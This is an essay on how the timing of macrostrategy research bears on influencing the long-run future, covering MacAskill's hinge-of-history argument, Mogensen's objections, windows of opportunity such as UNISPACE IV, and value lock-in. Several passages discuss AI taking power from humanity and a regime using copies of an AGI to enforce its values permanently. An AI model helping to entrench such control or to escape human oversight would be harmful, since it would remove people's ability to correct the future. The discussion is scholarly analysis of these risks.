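# Research Timing and Windows of Opportunity for Influencing the Long-Run Future

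## Why the timing of research might matter

Research into how to improve the long-run future tends to be slow, and governments, companies and donors may make the relevant decisions before it is finished. How much is such research worth if it may arrive late, and what could people do instead?

Suppose a government gives a commission ten years to work out how to govern a new technology, such as gene editing of human embryos. The commissioners consult widely, correct an early mistake, and in the tenth year recommend a licensing system that nobody had thought of at the start. But the legislature passed binding rules in the eighth year. Since then, firms have built clinics around those rules, a regulator has hired staff to enforce them, and neighbouring countries have copied them. The report could still help if a later government reopens the law, but it would have done far more good in year seven.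 Even a rough draft then might have done more good than the finished report.

Macrostrategy research is the study of which large-scale choices and priorities most affect the long-run future. *Macrostrategy research* (2026), an 80,000 Hours guide for people choosing careers, gives examples: sketching how a burst of AI-driven progress might unfold, asking how to govern resources if civilisation expands into space, ranking known problems, and working out what a good future would consist of. The field overlaps a good deal with global priorities research, a slightly older term for research into where a given amount of money or effort would do the most good.

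In this literature, the long-run future means centuries and millennia, and possibly billions of years. Economists often apply a discount rate to future effects, so that a harm counts for less the later it comes. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought this indefensible. He pointed out in *The Non-Identity Problem* (Parfit, 1984) that at a rate of 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. He granted that distant events are harder to predict, but thought the link between distance and predictability too rough to justify a fixed rate. Someone who agrees with him and thinks civilisation may last a very long time will conclude that most of what is at stake lies far ahead.

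Nobody can be sure how an action will affect the distant future, so writers on the subject compare actions by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The philosopher William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, gives an example that applies to research. A donor has resources that will do 1 unit of good if she spends them rightly and none if she does not, and she has a 60% chance of choosing rightly. The expected value is 0.6. If new evidence would raise her chance to 80%, the expected value would rise to 0.8, so she should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 units to get it. The evidence is worth that much only if she is certain to have it before she spends. If there is an even chance of that, it is worth 0.1, and if it is certain to come afterwards, it is worth nothing to this decision.

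Much macrostrategy research concerns existential risk. The *Macrostrategy Research Group* page of Oxford's now-closed Future of Humanity Institute defines existential risks as events that endanger the survival of Earth-originating intelligent life or threaten to drastically and permanently destroy our potential for a valuable future. Both extinction and a collapse from which nobody ever recovered would qualify. The permanence matters for timing because research could not improve any decisions after such an event.

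### The argument

The worry that the commission illustrates rests on four premises.

1. Macrostrategy research does good only by improving later decisions, and it does so after a lag.
2. The power of decisions to change the long-run future varies over time.
3. Much of that power may fall in a period that ends.
4. Some research will pay off only after that period has ended.

Therefore slow research loses part of its expected value, and quicker inquiry or direct action may be a better use of the same resources.

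The closing date, T, is the time from now until the period ends. Nobody knows T in advance, so it is treated as a probability distribution over dates. The payoff lag, L, is the time from starting a piece of research to the first decision it improves. Research that starts today helps within the period only if L is smaller than T. For the commission, T turned out to be eight years. L was longer than the ten years it took to finish the report, because somebody with power would still have to read it, believe it and have an occasion to use it.

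The premise about indirect effects is the least controversial. Giving What We Can's *Global priorities research*, a page from a charity that promotes effective giving, concedes that work of this kind identifies or ranks problems but does not solve them. Research also trains people and gives a subject academic standing, but any good these do also comes through what people later decide, so they lengthen the lag without removing it. It is harder to say how long the lag is. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the moral status of AI systems, which a few researchers took up when it had no obvious bearing on policy and which is now on the agenda at the AI company Anthropic. It estimates that successes of this sort take five or ten years. The field's supporters picked out these successes afterwards, so the typical lag is probably longer, and much research will have produced no benefit at all.

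The argument depends mostly on the claim that the power to influence the long-run future may be concentrated in a period that ends. If that power merely varied over time, it might be greatest a thousand years from now, and the research would not be urgent. It would not be very urgent if the power were spread evenly, either. A civilisation that lasted a billion years, with the same influence available in each, would lose only one part in a hundred million of the total from a ten-year delay. MacAskill makes a similar point about delays of a few centuries, and uses it to argue for saving resources. Delay matters more if influence is concentrated in one period and then runs out, for instance because the risk of extinction is unusually high for a time and then subsides, or because some technology will let the people who hold it fix their values in place permanently. The premise only needs to be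 that this may happen, because even a modest chance that the period ends before the research becomes useful lowers the research's expected value.

If the premises are true, slow research loses some of its value, but it doesn't follow that direct action is better, since that depends on how good the action would be without the research. In MacAskill's example, the donor who acts at once has a four in ten chance of wasting everything, and the example leaves out the chance of doing harm. 80,000 Hours gives the case of Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, a 1968 book that warned of imminent world famine. President Nixon signed a law creating a commission on population growth, many Indian states made sterilisation a condition of getting water, ration cards or a pay rise, and China adopted its one-child policy. The fears proved greatly exaggerated, and the measures often did great harm. How much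 of this Ehrlich caused is debatable (India had a family-planning programme well before 1968), but the case shows that a short lag is no advantage when the answer is wrong.

### Three choices that are easy to confuse

People who accept the argument may still disagree about what it recommends, often because they have different choices in mind.

Funders have to choose between doing research and acting now. A foundation that cares about embryo editing could pay for a commission to study how to regulate it, or it could pay people to campaign for whichever rules already look best. The choice depends mainly on whether the findings could change what the foundation does in time. If it would campaign for the same rules whatever the commissioners found, the research is a poor use of money, even if the opportunity to influence the rules will last for years.

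A foundation that opts for research must then choose between fast and slow research. *Michelle Hutchinson hopes to shape the world by shaping the ideas of intellectuals* (Wiblin, Hutchinson and Harris, 2017) records the views of Hutchinson, who was then setting up the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. Donors who want to know where to give this year need answers quickly, and much research for them had skipped the long timelines of academic work. Hutchinson illustrated the drawback with cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, which drew press attention in the 1970s before anyone had done much of the science. Academics in neighbouring fields resented this and tried to shut them out, and neither movement grew much. Hutchinson allowed that there may be several reasons for this, but if she is even partly right, quick and shallow work can make it harder for later, better work to get a hearing.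 The model for the slow route was neoliberalism, a fringe movement in economics in the 1940s and 1950s. By the 1980s, three or four decades later, it was a dominant movement in public policy, in part because its leaders had invested in training academics.

The remaining choice is between research now and research later. Someone who prefers research to campaigning, and thorough research to quick research, may still want the commission to begin in five years, when it will be clearer what the technology can do. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the best-known treatment of this question, argues that some kinds of work are worth most early and others late.

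If a window of opportunity will close soon, that favours fast research over slow and usually counts against starting late. Whether it favours action over research depends on whether any useful study could finish in time. It is also common to mistake a reason to delay research for a reason to act without it. For example, 80,000 Hours discusses the prospect that AI tools will soon make these questions easier to answer. That is a reason to postpone some research, but not a reason to think that campaigning on today's guesses is better than doing the research.

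### Where the argument comes from

Parfit supplied the idea of a decisive period. In 1984 he called the part of ethics that deals with future generations the most important part, because the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In 2011 he wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", and that a few centuries of wise conduct would bring humanity through its most dangerous and decisive period, after which our descendants could spread through the galaxy. He put the claim more strongly in a talk at the Oxford Union in 2015. As MacAskill observes, Parfit never argued for the claim in his written work, though in the talk he suggested that settling other planets would make later times less critical. Ord added the question of timing in a 2014 essay, where he asked when work on existential risk does the most good. In a 2019 forum post, *Are we living at the most influential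 time in history?*, and the 2020 paper that grew out of it, MacAskill defined the claim about a decisive period in terms of the choice between spending resources now and saving them, and concluded that on this definition it is probably false.

Parfit's version alone gives no reason to hurry. If the decisive period lasts a few centuries, there is time for an inquiry with a lag of forty years, and for another after it. The argument counts against slow research only when the decisive period (T) is about as long as the lag (L), and the prospect of advanced AI has led people to think it might be.

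### A field that expects to be slow

Supporters of macrostrategy research do not promise quick results. Giving What We Can recommends the field to donors but warns that progress "may be slow going" and that the work might yield only insignificant results for decades, though it might also quickly turn up something that changes everything. The 80,000 Hours guide to the field says the research is usually several steps away from anything a policymaker could use. *Work on macrostrategy research to help shape humanity's future* (Qureshi, 2026), which announced the guide, estimates that there are probably only dozens of dedicated researchers in the world and notes that they often cannot check their conclusions against reality.

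Some evidence from inside the field suggests that progress has been slow. Max Daniel (2020), in *What are novel major insights from longtermist macrostrategy or global priorities research found since 2015?*, asked other researchers for discoveries as significant as the claim that humanity's own activities pose a greater risk of extinction than nature does. Tobias Baumann answered that there had been none that were both that new and that significant, though he thought that many smaller insights and refinements had made the work worthwhile. Lukas Gloor suggested some candidates, including the idea of reducing long-term risks from malevolent people in power. A forum thread is weak evidence, and Daniel was asking for unusually important discoveries, but the people replying had more reason to overstate the field's progress than to understate it. Daniel suspected that the easy discoveries had already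 been made, and that further progress would need specialists working on narrow questions whose use might not be obvious at first, which would probably make the lags longer.

In the same month, 80,000 Hours' *Why I've come to think global priorities research is more important than I thought* judged recent progress reasonable or good. But its optimism rested partly on very short AI timelines having come to seem less likely, and it said its case might not apply to the "most urgency-focused forms" of concern for the long-run future. By 2026 the organisation's guide was citing the possibility of very rapid change from AI as a reason to go into macrostrategy. Such rapid change would make the questions matter more but leave less time to answer them, and the guide acknowledges that no one really knows the ideal window for acting on each issue.

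Hutchinson helped to set up the Global Priorities Institute in the hope that its ideas would gradually percolate into society, but it had less time than that model assumes. It opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025, with many areas of its research agendas still open by its own account. Others can continue the work, and the institute's papers may yet have an effect. Meanwhile, the horizons people plan around have shrunk. Writing in 2014, Ord allowed 25 to 35 years before most of the risk from AI would arrive. *Which questions can't we punt?* (2026) roughly guesses that AI will multiply humanity's capacity for strategic research a hundredfold in five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. Today's research may be superseded after that point, even if people can still influence the future. If the five-year guess is right, a new research programme that needed seven years, about as long as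 the institute lasted, would finish too late to avoid this.

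## What leverage over the future is and how windows close

People who worry about slow research assume that the power to shape the future can fall sharply after some date. Leverage is a measure of that power. Loosely, it is how much a unit of resources, such as a thousand dollars or a year of somebody's work, can change the expected value of the long-run future if used well at a given time. MacAskill defines a more exact version, influentialness, as the expected good that a person can do at a given time by spending a unit of resources directly, rather than investing it.

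### What the definition includes

Influentialness depends on the person as well as the time. MacAskill's example is a farmer in a rural part of the Central African Republic, who lacks a large foundation's opportunities to safeguard the long-run future. The present may be very influential for the foundation but not at all for the farmer. Influentialness also depends on what people could do, whether or not they do it. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become, and who could have talked him out of politics but chose not to, would have been highly influential even though they changed nothing.

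MacAskill leaves out investment, by which he means both putting money into financial markets and spending time recruiting more people who want to do good impartially. If he included it, earlier generations would almost always rank above later ones, because they could let their money grow and hand a larger sum to whichever later generation had the best opportunities.

The probabilities in "expected good" are our own, even when we are judging what somebody else will be able to do. Suppose your best option today would do 1 unit of good. You think there is a 50% chance that someone in the future will have an option worth 2 units, and a 50% chance that their best option will be worth only 0.5. On average they would do 1.25 units of good, so it is better to pass your resources on. If the chance of the better option is only 10%, the average is 0.65 and it is better to spend the resources yourself.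 The future person will know which option they have, but you have to decide before then.

How influential a time is also depends on what the person knows. A time is pivotal if a great deal depends on what somebody does, but it is influential for that person only if they also understand enough to turn resources into a better expected outcome. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped humanity's entire future but was in no position to find this out, and he describes that time as pivotal but not influential.

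Research can therefore raise leverage, but it can also arrive too late for anyone to use that leverage. In MacAskill's donor example, the new evidence makes the donor a third more influential, although her options stay the same. So the most influential time may come after the most pivotal one. In the invented figures below, influentialness is the good the best option would do multiplied by the chance of finding and choosing it.

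| Years from now | Good the best option would do | Chance of choosing it | Influentialness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 6 | 40% | 2.4 |
| 20 | 1 | 80% | 0.8 |

A foundation with these prospects would do the most good by spending in year 10, when the opportunities are worse but people understand them much better. Spending in year 20 would do less good than spending immediately. But the chance of choosing well improves through research, not just with time. If nobody did any research in the first decade, that chance might still be 10% in year 10, and influentialness would have fallen to 0.6.

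The definition leaves out whether the opportunity will still exist, which matters a good deal here. *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?*, a commentary on MacAskill's paper, calls it odd that he sets aside the yearly risk of extinction or lock-in. He does so because Philip Trammell's model of philanthropic saving, which he borrows from, already includes that risk in its discount rate. Someone planning research has to add the risk back. They need to know both how much a decision-maker could do with a finding in year 10 and the hazard rate (h), the chance per year that the window closes if it is still open.

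### Mogensen's objection

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, argues that MacAskill's definition is ambiguous in ways that affect his conclusions.

MacAskill's account of influence is ambiguous about whose beliefs count. He says that the probabilities are ours, but when he argues that an educated European in 1600 had less influence than we have, he points to that person's ignorance of how vast the future might be and to moral beliefs that we would now deplore. Ignorance does not stop an option from having great expected value when judged by our beliefs. It only makes people less likely to choose it. Mogensen suggests resolving the ambiguity by asking what people in 1600 would have chosen if they had been trying to do the most good. We would use their beliefs to work out the choice and ours to judge how good it was. On this approach, research raises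 influence by changing what well-meaning people would choose.

Mogensen finds the line between spending and investing harder to draw. MacAskill treats recruiting altruists as investment, but he seems to treat shaping a society's values through its religious institutions as direct spending, and Mogensen sees no reason to draw the line there. A natural definition of investment, as anything done for the sake of distant results, would make everything worth doing an investment for someone who cares mainly about the far future. That person would then have no choice to make between spending and investing.

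Research is hard to classify for the same reason. A foundation pays for a study up front, but the study does no good until it improves a later decision.

Mogensen also points out that the definition can be read in two ways. A time is influential on the absolute reading if direct spending does a lot of good then, and on the comparative reading if direct spending does much more good than investing would. Suppose that a unit of resources, whether spent directly or invested, could do 1 unit of good in 1900 and 5 units in 2000. Influence then rises fivefold on the absolute reading but stays the same on the comparative one. It would be a mistake to conclude from the absolute rise that saving for an even more influential future must be better, since investing is no better relative to spending than it was in 1900.

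The choice between a study and a campaign depends on the comparative reading, with research substituted for investment. A campaign could do a great deal of good now and still be the worse choice, because the study might improve other decisions that are just as influential. Estimating the study's value still requires the absolute reading. If its findings will arrive in ten years, their value depends on how much people can do with them then.

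### Extinction and the time of perils

A window of opportunity is a period when people can change a long-run outcome far more easily than they could afterwards, and extinction would close every such window.

MacAskill takes the phrase "time of perils" from the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, humanity became able to destroy itself when it invented nuclear weapons, and it will soon be able to design pathogens that could kill everyone. If humanity survives, within a few centuries it will either have learned to control these dangers or have spread out among the planets, where a single disaster could not reach everyone. The window can therefore close through extinction or because the danger has passed, and in both cases a finding about how to prevent extinction would come too late to be of much use.

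The period matters as much as its proponents think only if the danger is temporary. Suppose that the risk of extinction is 10% this century and that every century of civilisation is equally valuable. If the risk stays at 10% in every later century, civilisation would survive nine more centuries on average, and removing this century's risk would add only one. Now suppose that the risk drops to zero after this century and that civilisation then lasts a billion years, or ten million centuries. Removing this century's risk would add 10% of that, or a million centuries, on average. MacAskill makes the same point without the figures, and adds that people must also be able to reduce the risk, because an unusually dangerous century in which nobody could do so would be of merely historical interest.

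He has since come to think that human extinction would determine less of the long-run future than it appears to. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, he estimates that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there is a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If all life on Earth ended, he thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would one day settle our part of the universe. If we assume that those civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction might be worth, say, 75% less than it would otherwise seem. These are guesses, and they affect how much is at stake more than when research is needed.

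### Value lock-in

Lock-in is a state in which values, institutions or a distribution of power are very hard to change for a very long time. According to MacAskill's second worldview, value lock-in, some technology will let the people or machines in control at the time keep their values in force indefinitely. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom he associates most closely with this view, expect the technology to be an AI system far more intelligent than humanity. Its goals, or those of whoever controlled it, would determine what happened to all the resources that civilisation could ever reach.

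The Forethought essay, following an earlier analysis by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how a dominant government could do this deliberately. The government would write a constitution and build an artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) whose goal is to enforce that constitution. It would make every military and police system obey the constitution, and keep copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident could destroy them all. It would also reload the original copy from time to time to check that later versions still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this check to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever a court had to interpret the American constitution.

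Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in by how much it reduces uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. Far fewer outcomes have any real chance after a lock-in than before it. A society could therefore keep changing after a lock-in, as long as an observer could predict much better than before where it would end up.

The window for preventing permanent rule may close before the technology that makes such rule possible exists. MacAskill describes leaders who can at first secure their power for only ten years. They use those ten years to secure another twenty, and the twenty to secure another forty, until they can stay in power for good. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Research on how to prevent permanent rule would do the most good before the first ten years began, when nothing that looked permanent had happened yet.

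### Precedents and lead times

Windows can also close through ordinary politics. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives several examples while arguing that people cannot leave every problem to advanced AI. In an intelligence explosion, AI takes over research, including research on AI itself, and technology advances extremely fast. Some opportunities to prepare for it will be gone before it starts.

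One reason is that rules tend to stay in place once countries have agreed on them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has lasted nearly sixty years almost unchanged. Governments are now developing norms for autonomous weapons that could affect how many drones countries build later. Rules for space might matter for much longer. MacAskill thinks that a star system may prove far easier to defend than to conquer, in which case whoever received it first could keep it indefinitely. A rule of "finders keepers" would favour whichever groups were strongest when settlement began, and an auction would favour the richest. But a rule written this decade would have such an effect only if it survived until then and still bound countries that had become powerful enough to ignore it.

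MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027. They cited plans for UNISPACE IV, a United Nations conference that would mark the treaty's sixtieth anniversary. *UNISPACE IV Draft Report Language* (2025), from the UN's Office for Outer Space Affairs, records that the UN's space committee had noted the proposal in 2024. Two years later, the committee had still not agreed to go ahead. *COPUOS at a turning point* (Martinez, 2026) reports that many states wanted to hold the conference in 2027, but the committee takes every decision by consensus and did not reach one. Austria offered to host it and pay a substantial part of the cost, which still left a shortfall. The committee also failed to adopt its own report, so it had no agreed agenda for 2027. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer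 Space, 69th session, 858th meeting* (2026), the chair proposed to settle the conference's aims, form and dates by a silence procedure, in which a text passes unless a state objects before a deadline. Italy would then take the outcome to the General Assembly's 2026 session.

Even if the conference takes place, it may not produce rules as lasting as the treaty's. UNOOSA's *UNISPACE IV negotiating document* proposes opening with two days of high-level speeches in place of the committee's usual general debate. A researcher who cut short a study of space governance in 2025 to be ready for 2027 would have given up some depth for a deadline that soon became doubtful. But the delay doesn't guarantee more time, because states and companies may settle some of the same questions through what they do on the Moon while delegates are still negotiating. The committee now has 110 members and decides by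 consensus, so replacing an old rule is as hard as agreeing on a new one.

Other windows close early because decisions take a long time to put into effect. If a very powerful AI system will arrive in eight years, and replacing the head of the agency that will regulate it takes three years, advice about whom to appoint has to arrive within five years. MacAskill and Moorhouse think appointments are especially important because the people in office when superintelligence arrives will have a large say in how anyone uses it. Politicians and chief executives usually serve for years, and finding a replacement can take months or years more. Treaties and new institutions also take a long time to establish, and better AI would not necessarily speed them up much.

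Faster technological progress makes these delays more harmful. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the American drug regulator, which held a key meeting on the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly in part because it has to announce such meetings at least fifteen days ahead. They also imagine twentieth-century history running ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed the Americans would have chosen a different and much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

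### The veil of ignorance

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. The philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" is an imagined situation in which people choose their society's rules without knowing what position they will have in it. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply it to the United States and China. Before either country has built superintelligence, both could promise that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits.

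A guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of winning all of them. Both give it the same share on average, but the first fifth of the resources would be enough to keep the country safe and make its people very rich, and the remaining four-fifths would add much less.

Suppose, for illustration, that a country values a share of the total at the square root of that share, so having everything is worth 1. The guaranteed 20% is then worth about 0.45. The gamble, a 20% chance of everything, is worth 0.2, the same as a guaranteed 4%. But once the country knows it has won, it would have to give up something worth 1 for something worth 0.45, so it no longer has a selfish reason to agree.

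The opportunity shrinks gradually as the result becomes clearer. In this model, a country with a probability *p* of winning will accept any guaranteed share larger than *p*². If it has one rival, whose chance is 1 − *p*, the smallest shares the two will accept add up to *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which leaves 2*p*(1 − *p*) to bargain over. This is half of the total when the odds are even, 18% when one side is 90% likely to win, and nothing when the result is certain. Overconfidence can end the bargaining much sooner. If each country thinks it has an 80% chance, each will insist on at least 64%, so no division can satisfy both.

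The square root is only an illustration, and a government that wanted to dominate for its own sake might prefer the gamble. The winner might also break its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible would be very hard. Research could help with this problem, and a solution would be worth most while both countries still thought they might lose.

The same thing can happen within a country. Almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no small group should be able to seize complete control of the government. Once it is clear who could use AI to seize control, those people will have a reason to resist any restriction and more power to do so.

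### Deadlines, declines and windows that reopen

How much value a late insight loses depends on how its window closes. If there is a hard deadline, such as extinction or a vote that will never be repeated, the insight keeps its full value until the deadline and has none afterward. Its expected value therefore depends on its chance of arriving in time, as with the donor's evidence.

Other windows close gradually. The room for a bargain between rivals shrinks as one of them pulls ahead, and a new regulation becomes harder to change as more firms build their business around it. Suppose an insight loses half its value for every five years it is delayed. After a ten-year delay, it still has a quarter of its original value. Five more years of research make sense only if they will more than double the good the insight could do at any given date.

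A window that closes at a hard deadline is easy to confuse in advance with one that closes gradually. Nobody knows when the deadline will fall, so the expected value of an insight declines smoothly over time in both cases. But they call for different precautions. If a deadline might fall at any time, there is a strong case for having a rough answer ready early, because otherwise there may be nothing to offer when the decision comes. Having no early answer matters less when the window closes gradually, because a late one still does some good.

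A third kind of window closes and later reopens. If a legislature reviews its law on embryo editing every fifteen years, a report that comes out two years after one review has to wait thirteen years for the next. People live under a worse law in the meantime, and some of the harm may be permanent, but the report can still improve the law after that if somebody remembers it. It helps to publish the findings and to train people who will still understand them at the next review.

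### How lasting the closures are

Rulers have often tried to settle a question permanently and failed. The Forethought essay mentions Mary I of England, who burned Protestants at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. She died childless in 1558, after five years on the throne. Her half-sister Elizabeth I soon outlawed the Mass and later executed scores of Catholics. A scholar who had worked out a better religious settlement in 1556 could reasonably have concluded that he was too late, but Parliament was writing a new settlement within three years.

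Some attempts succeeded. Between 1209 and 1229, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. Mary, by contrast, left many Protestants alive, including her heir. The essay also notes that castles and trenches made territory much easier to defend until attackers developed weapons that could overcome them. From the historical record alone, it would be sensible to expect many windows that seem closed to reopen.

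MacAskill replies that the causes of these failures may not last. Mary died, but an AI system would not have to, and people may learn to stop ageing. Her successor had different values, but future rulers may be able to design successors, and even subjects, who agree with them. New weapons defeated the castle, but a civilisation that had discovered every important technology would face no more such surprises. He compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest in one slot.

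MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to lock-in, meaning an effect that could easily not have happened, that lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole lifespan, and that predictably makes the future better or worse in expectation. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power from humanity. He presents this as his own view and does not derive it. If he is right, a good deal will remain open, since a fall of a third in the variance reduces the standard deviation, a more intuitive measure of the spread of outcomes, by only about 18%. But the figure is an average, so it fits two different situations. There could be a one-in-three chance that everything is settled this century, which would be like a hard deadline that may never come,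 or a third of the variance could be certain to disappear, which would be more like a gradual decline.

Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives reasons to expect more reversals. He criticises scenarios in which humans lose control to AI slowly and without much resistance. In his view, these scenarios include feedback that makes the process worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as political movements and open conflict. People also react to what they expect, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička concludes that the course of AI may branch, reverse or change abruptly. Expecting a window to close could make people organise to keep it open, but it could equally make them rush to seize whatever they can, which would close it sooner.

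Jedlička's mechanisms work mainly before and during the spread of advanced AI, while people who disagree can still act on it. MacAskill's most worrying cases come later, when a regime may have designed its own population or put machines in charge of enforcing its laws. The two accounts are therefore largely compatible. A closure that depends on living rulers, ordinary laws or an international committee can probably be reversed, even if that takes decades, but one that AGI enforces might not be reversible.

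An institution that people can change now could later become nearly permanent. MacAskill points out that the American constitution has preserved some of its founders' liberal values for well over two centuries, and that these values might last almost indefinitely if the United States built superintelligence first and used it to enforce institutions based on them. Americans can still amend their constitution, so research on which parts would be dangerous to make permanent could still be useful if it is done before anyone has a machine enforce them.

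## Whether we live in such a window now

Many windows of opportunity close without much effect on the distant future. Slow macrostrategy research has a special problem only if people today have unusual power over the long run and may soon lose it. Parfit believed something close to this. In a 2020 paper, MacAskill argues against a bold version of the claim, that we are among the very most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live. He suggests defining "the very most influential" as the top million.

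### The base-rate argument

MacAskill first estimates how likely the claim is before considering the evidence. If all you know is that you are one of Scotland's 5.4 million people, your chance of being among its hundred funniest is 100 in 5.4 million. This follows from what Bostrom named the self-sampling assumption, which says you should reason as if you were a randomly chosen person from your world. If a hundred trillion people are yet to live, the chance that you are among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. If humanity settles just 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, there may be a trillion trillion people to come, and the chance falls to one in a million trillion.

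Strong evidence can overcome a low starting probability, or prior. A Bayes factor measures the strength of evidence as the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds, which are the odds given the evidence. (A footnote in MacAskill's paper defines the Bayes factor as the posterior odds, but his arithmetic is right.) Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 means raising the odds from about 1 to 100 million to 1 to 9, which takes a Bayes factor of about 11 million. MacAskill rounds this to 10 million.

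For comparison, a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3. The case that the present is decisive rests on informal arguments about future events, which few outside critics had examined when MacAskill wrote. He doubts that these arguments could be three million times as strong as the evidence from a good trial. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the Bayes factors of independent pieces of evidence multiply, so fifteen such trials would together provide enough evidence. But the arguments are not independent in this way, because most of them depend on the same few judgements about future technology.

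MacAskill also thinks the claim is "fishy", which is different from improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, but we don't doubt it when we see one. If the cards came out in perfect order, we would suspect that nobody had shuffled them, because that is not very unlikely and would explain the order. Similarly, bad reasoning could easily explain why people conclude that they live at the most important time in history.

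*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* puts rough numbers on this. Suppose people in the most influential century would certainly see signs that it was the most influential, and people in one in every hundred other centuries would see equally convincing signs. Seeing such signs then gives a Bayes factor of 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 that this century is the most influential to a posterior of only about 1 in 1,000. MacAskill thinks one century in a hundred is conservative, given how momentous the Reformation or the world wars must have seemed. His own posterior was between 0.1% and 1%, though he called these numbers made up and unstable.

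One of MacAskill's examples is Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the other Chinese states because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". MacAskill takes this to show that people overrate the importance of what is happening around them. But it isn't clear that Li Si was wrong. The Qin dynasty collapsed after about fifteen years, but China had emperors for most of the next two thousand. MacAskill adds that people who want more action on extinction risk, including himself, have a motive to conclude that the risk is high.

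### Replies about the prior

In a comment on the 2019 post, Ord agreed that the evidence probably could not overcome a prior as low as MacAskill's, but he rejected the prior. Extinction or permanent lock-in would prevent anything comparable from happening later. If every century carries the same risk of such an event, a later century is less likely to be the one in which it happens, since all the earlier ones have to pass without it.

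Nobody knows the risk per century, but Laplace's rule of succession gives an estimate. It starts by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the event has not happened in *n* periods, its chance of happening in the next one is then 1/(*n* + 2). Ord prefers a variant that gives more weight to very high and very low risks, which yields 1/(2*n* + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is roughly 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 4,000. But Ord would measure history in lives rather than years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which makes the coming century a much bigger share of history and raises the chance to about 5% or 2.5%.

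MacAskill objected that the first human, applying Laplace's rule, would have given herself a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow. He also objected that the result depends on where the count begins, since starting at the industrial revolution gives a very different figure from starting at the first mammals. His third objection was that the probabilities do not add up to 1. If there will only ever be three people, the rule gives them chances of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12 of being the most influential, which sum to 3/4, although one of them must be.

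Ord replied that he would not apply the rule to strength, but would use it where nobody knows how many people there will be, or where an event can happen only once. The missing quarter is then the chance that the event does not happen in any of the three lifetimes. He also objected that MacAskill's prior rules out too much. If humanity died out in the next century, few people would be surprised to learn that this century or the next had been the most influential. So a prior that makes our being influential almost impossible also makes extinction or lock-in next century almost impossible, whatever the evidence about weapons or AI.

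The 5% figure is more vulnerable to the problem of where to start counting. Ord offered it mainly as an illustration, and his main point was that the prior should decline over time. One commenter in the discussion averaged over several simple patterns of rising or falling influence and estimated about a 2% chance that the most influential moment will come in the next thousand years, and a more than 50% chance that it has already passed. Reasonable methods give answers as far apart as 5% and one in a million trillion, so we can conclude little from the prior.

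Ord's question is also more useful for planning research, because a planner needs to know how likely a window is to close before the findings arrive and does not need to rank the present against every other time. Even the 5% figure comes to only about half a percent per decade if the risk is spread evenly over the century. Anyone who expects an important window to close in the 2030s must therefore be relying on specific evidence about the present.

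Mogensen objects that MacAskill's version of the claim assumes humanity will survive for a very long time, so anyone who knew it was true would have no reason to work on preventing extinction this century. Parfit meant almost the opposite, that our survival is in doubt. Mogensen suggests claiming instead that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which is compatible with a serious risk of extinction soon.

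If *N* is the number of people to come, in millions, the chance of being among the million most influential is the average of 1/*N* over the possible values of *N*, which can be very different from 1 divided by the average of *N*. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. In that case a million people are 1 in 7,700 of the total, so the prior is at least a tenth of that, or 1 in 77,000. This is more than thirteen orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion.

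Raising a prior of 1 in 77,000 to 1 in 10 still takes a Bayes factor of about 8,600. But that prior is low mostly because the question is whether you are among the million most influential people in your generation. If the question is instead whether this is the most influential century, and only present and future people count, a 10% chance that this century is the last gives a prior of at least 10%. Vasco Grilo, commenting on a forum post about Mogensen's paper, also counted past people and estimated a prior of just under 1% for this century.

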